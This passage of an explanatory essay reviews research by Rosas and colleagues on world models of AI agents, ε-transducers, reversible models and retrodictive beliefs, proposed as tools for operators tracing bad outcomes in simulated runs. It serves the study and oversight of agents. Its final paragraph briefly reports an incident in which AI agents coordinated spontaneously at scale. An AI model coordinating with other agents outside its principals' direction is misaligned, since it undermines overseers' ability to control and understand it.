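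The same paper shows that simplifying an agent's interface by hiding information can make the agent's best predictive model more complicated. With both machines visible, the ideal beliefs needed 8 dimensions. When the researchers hid the actions of one machine, the two beliefs became entangled and needed about 22. The trained networks also used more dimensions with those actions hidden in all ten comparisons, averaging 27 instead of 16.

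All of these networks were small, and the researchers generated the training data from processes for which they could calculate the correct beliefs. Nobody knows the correct beliefs for the text that a commercial language model learns from. These networks also learned only to predict, whereas an agent in a sandbox has usually learned to achieve a goal.

### Agents with goals

In *General agents contain world models* (2025), Jonathan Richens and colleagues prove that an agent competent at a wide range of long-horizon goals must have learned a model of its environment, and they give an algorithm for recovering that model. Myopic agents, which pursue only immediate goals, need not have one.

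An agent's choices can reveal probabilities in its world. Suppose an agent must choose between two goals for 100 tosses of a biased coin, getting at most k heads or getting more than k. A competent agent will choose "more than k" when k is small and "at most k" when k is large. The value of k at which it switches reveals the coin's bias to within a few per cent. Many different worlds would lead a myopic agent to the same choice, because it only has to pick the best next action.

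This result fills part of the gap left by Theorem 3, since it starts from success at goals and doesn't assume perfect prediction. But it applies to agents that can handle many goals, so it may not cover a controller trained for a single task. Richens and colleagues also point out that the world model must be encoded in the agent's activations, because the agent's behaviour is a function of them. The information is therefore there, but a probe may not be able to read it easily. A later paper, *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026), extends the result to worlds that the agent only partly observes, which is the usual situation for an agent behind an interface.

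### When the predictive model is infinite

A world with few hidden states can have infinitely many predictive states. Suppose a machine switches between two coins. Coin A shows heads with probability 3/4 and coin B with probability 1/4, and after each toss the machine changes coins with probability 1/10. At first both coins are equally likely. After one head, Bayes' rule raises the probability of coin A to 0.75, and allowing for a possible change of coins lowers it to 0.70. After a second head it is 0.80, and after a third about 0.838. With more heads it keeps rising towards about 0.858 but never reaches it. Each additional head therefore slightly changes the chance of heads on the next toss, so the ε-transducer needs a separate state for every length of run.

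With more hidden states, the beliefs can form intricate fractals, as they do for Mess3. Rosas and colleagues take this as a reason to study approximate models. An operator who has the two-coin machine can still simulate an ideal observer by tracking one number, the probability of coin A, even though it can take infinitely many values. But the operator can't list every state of knowledge an agent could be in, or check each one against a safety rule, unless there are finitely many.

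Merging similar states gives a simpler model. After three heads from the start, the chance of another is about 0.669, and a longer run cannot raise it above 0.680. Treating all runs of three or more heads as one state therefore changes the next prediction by about 0.01 at most. Approximate bisimulation does this systematically, merging states whose behaviour differs by less than a chosen tolerance. Rate-distortion methods instead fix the amount of memory and look for the states that lose the least predictive accuracy.

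Trained networks also make approximations. In another experiment, Shai and colleagues replaced some of the symbols from their five processes with random ones. An observer can't tell which symbols are genuine, so beliefs about the five processes become correlated, and tracking each process separately loses information. At every noise level, the networks still settled on about 10 dimensions within a few hundred training steps. With heavy noise, they later used more dimensions and recovered some of the lost accuracy, but with light noise, they continued to track the processes almost separately throughout training. An operator who searched those networks for the exact beliefs might look for distinctions that the networks never learned.

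## Tracing an outcome back to its causes

If a simulated run ends badly, the operator will want to know which earlier states and events led there. Rosas and colleagues call this analysis reverse interpretability. They hope it could reveal "danger zones", states of the world that tend to lead to bad outcomes. Their first tool is a world model that runs backwards, from the last state to the first.

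### Running a world model backwards

A hidden Markov model, which has no actions, always has a reverse version. In the two-coin machine, coin A shows heads with probability 3/4, and the coins switch with probability 1/10 after each toss. If both coins are equally likely at first, they remain so. Then, if coin A is in use now, Bayes' rule gives a probability of 0.9 that it was also in use one step earlier, and 0.9 × 3/4 = 0.675 that it was in use then and showed heads. Repeating the calculation for every combination of coin and face gives the reverse machine, which starts from the last coin and generates the run backwards. If the first coin were always A, the reverse probabilities would change from step to step, but a reverse machine would still exist.

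Applying Bayes' rule requires knowing how likely each earlier state was before taking the later state into account. In a hidden Markov model, this probability depends only on the time step. In a transducer, it can also depend on the agent's earlier actions, which a machine working backwards from the end has not yet received.

Rosas and colleagues call a transducer *reversible* if there is a reverse kernel κᴿ such that

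p(y₀,…,yₜ, s₀,…,sₜ₊₁ | a₀,…,aₜ) = p(sₜ₊₁ | a₀,…,aₜ) · κᴿ(yₜ, sₜ | aₜ, sₜ₊₁) · … · κᴿ(y₀, s₀ | a₀, s₁)

Each factor takes a later state and the action that led to it, and gives the probability of the outcome and the earlier state. Theorem 4 states that such a kernel exists exactly when, at every step t of a run with actions a₀ to aₙ,

p(sₜ | sₜ₊₁, a₀,…,aₙ) = p(sₜ | sₜ₊₁, aₜ)

In words, if we know the later state and the action taken between the two states, the other actions must tell us nothing more about the earlier state. Actions taken afterwards never do, because a transducer's states don't depend on future actions. The condition is therefore really about the actions that came before. When it holds, the reverse kernel is

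κᴿ(y, s | a, s′) = κ(y, s′ | a, s) · p(s | a) / p(s′ | a)

The *delay channel*, which repeats each action one step later, fails this test. Its state is the last action, which it outputs at the next step and then replaces with the new one. Suppose each action is 0 or 1, and the agent's second action is 1. The state afterwards is 1, whereas the state before it was the same as the first action, which could have been 0 or 1. The later state and the action in between therefore don't determine the earlier state. A reverse machine would have to output a copy of each action before receiving it, which breaks the rule that future actions can't affect past outcomes. Many computer operations have the same problem. For example, after an agent overwrites a file, it's impossible to work out the old contents from the new ones, because the old contents depended on earlier commands.

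A larger model of the same interface can still meet the condition for reversibility. If the state is the full record of actions and outcomes, deleting the last entry gives the earlier state, so the condition always holds. Every interface therefore has at least one reversible transducer, although Rosas and colleagues write as if some had none. Reversibility is a property of the model rather than the interface. But a reversible model can need a lot of memory. Any reversible model of the delay channel has to store almost the entire sequence of past actions, because the reverse machine must output each one before receiving it. After n actions it needs at least 2ⁿ⁻¹ states, which is 512 after ten.

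### Reversing the card deck

Rosas and colleagues say the deck of cards is irreversible when the robot can both shuffle it and move the top card to the bottom. Whether this is true depends on how the deck starts, which they do not specify.

Suppose the four-card deck starts in the known pattern RRBB and the robot's second action is a shuffle. If its first action was a move, the pattern before the second action was certainly RBBR. If its first action was also a shuffle, that pattern could have been any of the six, with probability 1/6 each. In either case, the pattern after the second action doesn't help identify the one before it. The earlier state therefore depends on the first action, and the model is irreversible.

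If the deck starts shuffled, each of the 24 orders has probability 1/24, and the condition holds. A move turns each order into a different one and a shuffle makes them all equally likely, so every order still has probability 1/24 after any sequence of actions. Earlier actions therefore add no information about the deck's order. The two probabilities in the formula for κᴿ cancel, so the reverse machine uses the same numbers as the original. It undoes a move by putting the bottom card back on top, and a shuffle by picking any of the 24 orders at random. The same argument works for any world in which every action preserves the starting probabilities.

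An operator could use this machine to trace a bad state. If BBRR is the bad pattern and the last two actions were moves, the deck must have gone from RRBB to RBBR to BBRR. If the last action was a shuffle, all six patterns are equally likely before it, so the operator can't trace the state back any further.

Rosas and colleagues suggest replacing the shuffle with an action that moves the bottom card to the top. The robot's two actions then undo each other, so the later state and the action always determine the earlier state, however the deck starts. But this is very restrictive. They show that if every action in a world with finitely many states can be undone in this way, the earlier state and the action also determine the later state. Chance can then affect the starting state and the outcomes, but not how the state changes. A robot with these two actions can only rotate the deck, so it can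 never get from RRBB to RBRB.

The deck also shows that a reversible model may differ from the smallest predictive one. The ε-transducer, whose 11 states describe what the robot knows, fails the test even if the deck starts shuffled. Suppose again that the second action is a shuffle, which returns the ε-transducer to its empty list. Before that shuffle, the list was empty if the first action was also a shuffle, but held one colour if it was a move.

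| Model of a deck that starts shuffled | States | Predictive? | Reversible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour patterns | 6 | No | Yes |
| ε-transducer | 11 | Yes | No |
| Full record | Unlimited | Yes | Yes |

### Beliefs about the past

Irreversibility matters much less when an operator investigates a finished run, because they will usually have a log of all the actions. In an appendix, Rosas and colleagues show that any transducer can be run backwards if each step may use the whole sequence of actions. Irreversibility only rules out a reverse machine that uses one action at a time. The operator first calculates how likely each state was at each step, given the logged actions, and then applies Bayes' rule, working back from the end. For example, if a deck started as RRBB and the log records a move and then a shuffle, the operator can infer that the pattern before the shuffle was RBBR.

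The log will usually contain the outcomes as well. A *retrodictive belief* is a probability distribution over an earlier state of the world, given what happened afterwards. Theorem 5 calculates it from a matrix with a row for each possible last state and a column for each possible first state. Each entry is the probability of that pair of states, given the record:

ρ = T · ρ₀ / Z

Here ρ₀ is a diagonal matrix of the starting probabilities, T is the product of the transducer's matrices for the recorded actions and outcomes, and Z makes the entries of ρ sum to one. Summing each row of ρ gives the ordinary forward belief about the last state, and summing each column gives the retrodictive belief about the first state.

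Suppose the deck starts shuffled and the robot moves each card to the bottom after seeing it. It sees red, then black, then black again. The matrix starts with six non-zero entries and loses some with each card:

| Colours seen | Possible first patterns, each with its current pattern | Probability of each pair |
|---|---|---|
| None | All six, unchanged | 1/6 |
| Red | RRBB → RBBR, RBRB → BRBR, RBBR → BBRR | 1/3 |
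| Red, black | RBRB → RBRB, RBBR → BRRB | 1/2 |
| Red, black, black | RBBR → RRBB | 1 |

If the third card had been red, the first pattern would have been RBRB. Either way, three cards reduce the possible starting patterns from six to three, then two, then one.

The matrix also records how the two beliefs are connected. After red and black, there are two possible first patterns and two possible current ones, but only two of the four combinations can occur. A shuffle removes this connection. If the robot sees red and then shuffles, any of the three possible first patterns can go with any of the six current ones, and each of the 18 pairs has probability 1/18. Nothing the robot sees after that can change its belief about the first pattern, which stays at 1/3 for each of the three.

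Multiplying the matrix on the left adds a later step to the record, and multiplying it on the right adds an earlier one. For an irreversible model, the matrix that adds an earlier step may not describe any transducer, but the resulting beliefs are still correct as long as the starting state is independent of the actions that follow.

The operator can investigate a step in the middle of a run by taking the forward belief at that step as the starting distribution and applying the formula to the rest of the record. Engineers call this Bayesian smoothing, and Rosas and colleagues cite a 1970 textbook that covers it. Their contribution is to bring it into the theory of transducers and propose it as a safety tool.

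### How much this explains

A state that often precedes failures may be common rather than dangerous. Suppose a simulated world spends 99 per cent of its time in an ordinary state, where the chance of an accident is 1 per cent, and the rest in a rare state, where the chance is 50 per cent. By Bayes' rule, about two thirds of accidents start from the ordinary state, because 0.99 × 0.01 is almost twice 0.01 × 0.5, even though the rare state is 50 times as dangerous. To find dangerous states, an operator has to compare how likely each state is after an accident with how likely it is overall, or run the model forwards from each state.

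The formula that Rosas and colleagues give for tracing a bad state uses the agent's actions and the final state, but not the outcomes along the way, so it is reliable only if the agent chose its actions without regard to what it saw. Suppose a robot starts with a shuffled deck, moves the card after seeing red and shuffles after seeing black. If its first logged action is a shuffle, the first colour must have been black, but the formula gives red and black equal probability.

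An appendix to *From monoliths to modules* helps to explain the error by showing that the probability of a run is the product of a factor for the world and a factor for the agent. The agent's factor depends on the outcomes, so leaving it out distorts any inference about them. But once the outcomes are known, that factor is the same for every hidden state, so it cancels. Retrodictive beliefs use the outcomes, so they are correct for any agent that acts only on its record of actions and outcomes.

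Because of this cancellation, retrodictive beliefs also contain no information about why the agent acted as it did. If a second robot shuffled at random and happened to produce the same record as the robot that shuffles after black, the beliefs about the deck would be identical for both. An operator could work out which pattern the deck was in, but not whether the robot was trying to avoid black cards. To learn that, the operator would have to run the robot again with different cards or examine its program.

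Even a complete account of the hidden states may not determine what would have happened if the agent had acted differently. Suppose an agent can press one of two buttons, and each turns on a red light half the time and a green light otherwise. In one world, a single coin toss decides the colour whichever button the agent presses. In another, a separate toss decides the colour for each button. The two worlds have the same interface. But if the agent presses the left button and gets red, pressing the right one would also have given red in the first world, and would have given red with probability 1/2 in the second.

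Rosas and colleagues suggest using retrodictive beliefs for this kind of counterfactual reasoning. They also describe a model, nicknamed Sunef the prophet, that fixes in advance what would happen under every possible sequence of actions. It could be used to answer any such question, but its answer would be wrong if the real world used a single coin for all the buttons, because the model makes a separate random draw for each one. A model with the same interface as the real world is enough for observing how an agent behaves, but it must also have the right mechanism to answer questions about causes.

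The paper does not demonstrate reverse interpretability on any trained agent or working simulator, and there appears to be no published application yet. The methods in *From monoliths to modules* could narrow the search, though that paper doesn't cover reversal. In its Mars rover example, an operator tracing a flat battery could at first ignore the navigation module. The operator might need it later to explain why the rover issued its motor commands, since the rover may have chosen them based on its camera images.

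Rosas has since written about a real failure, the Hugging Face incident, in which AI agents spontaneously coordinated on a large scale and some sacrificed themselves for no clear reason. Rosas proposes explanations based on evolutionary biology and economics.
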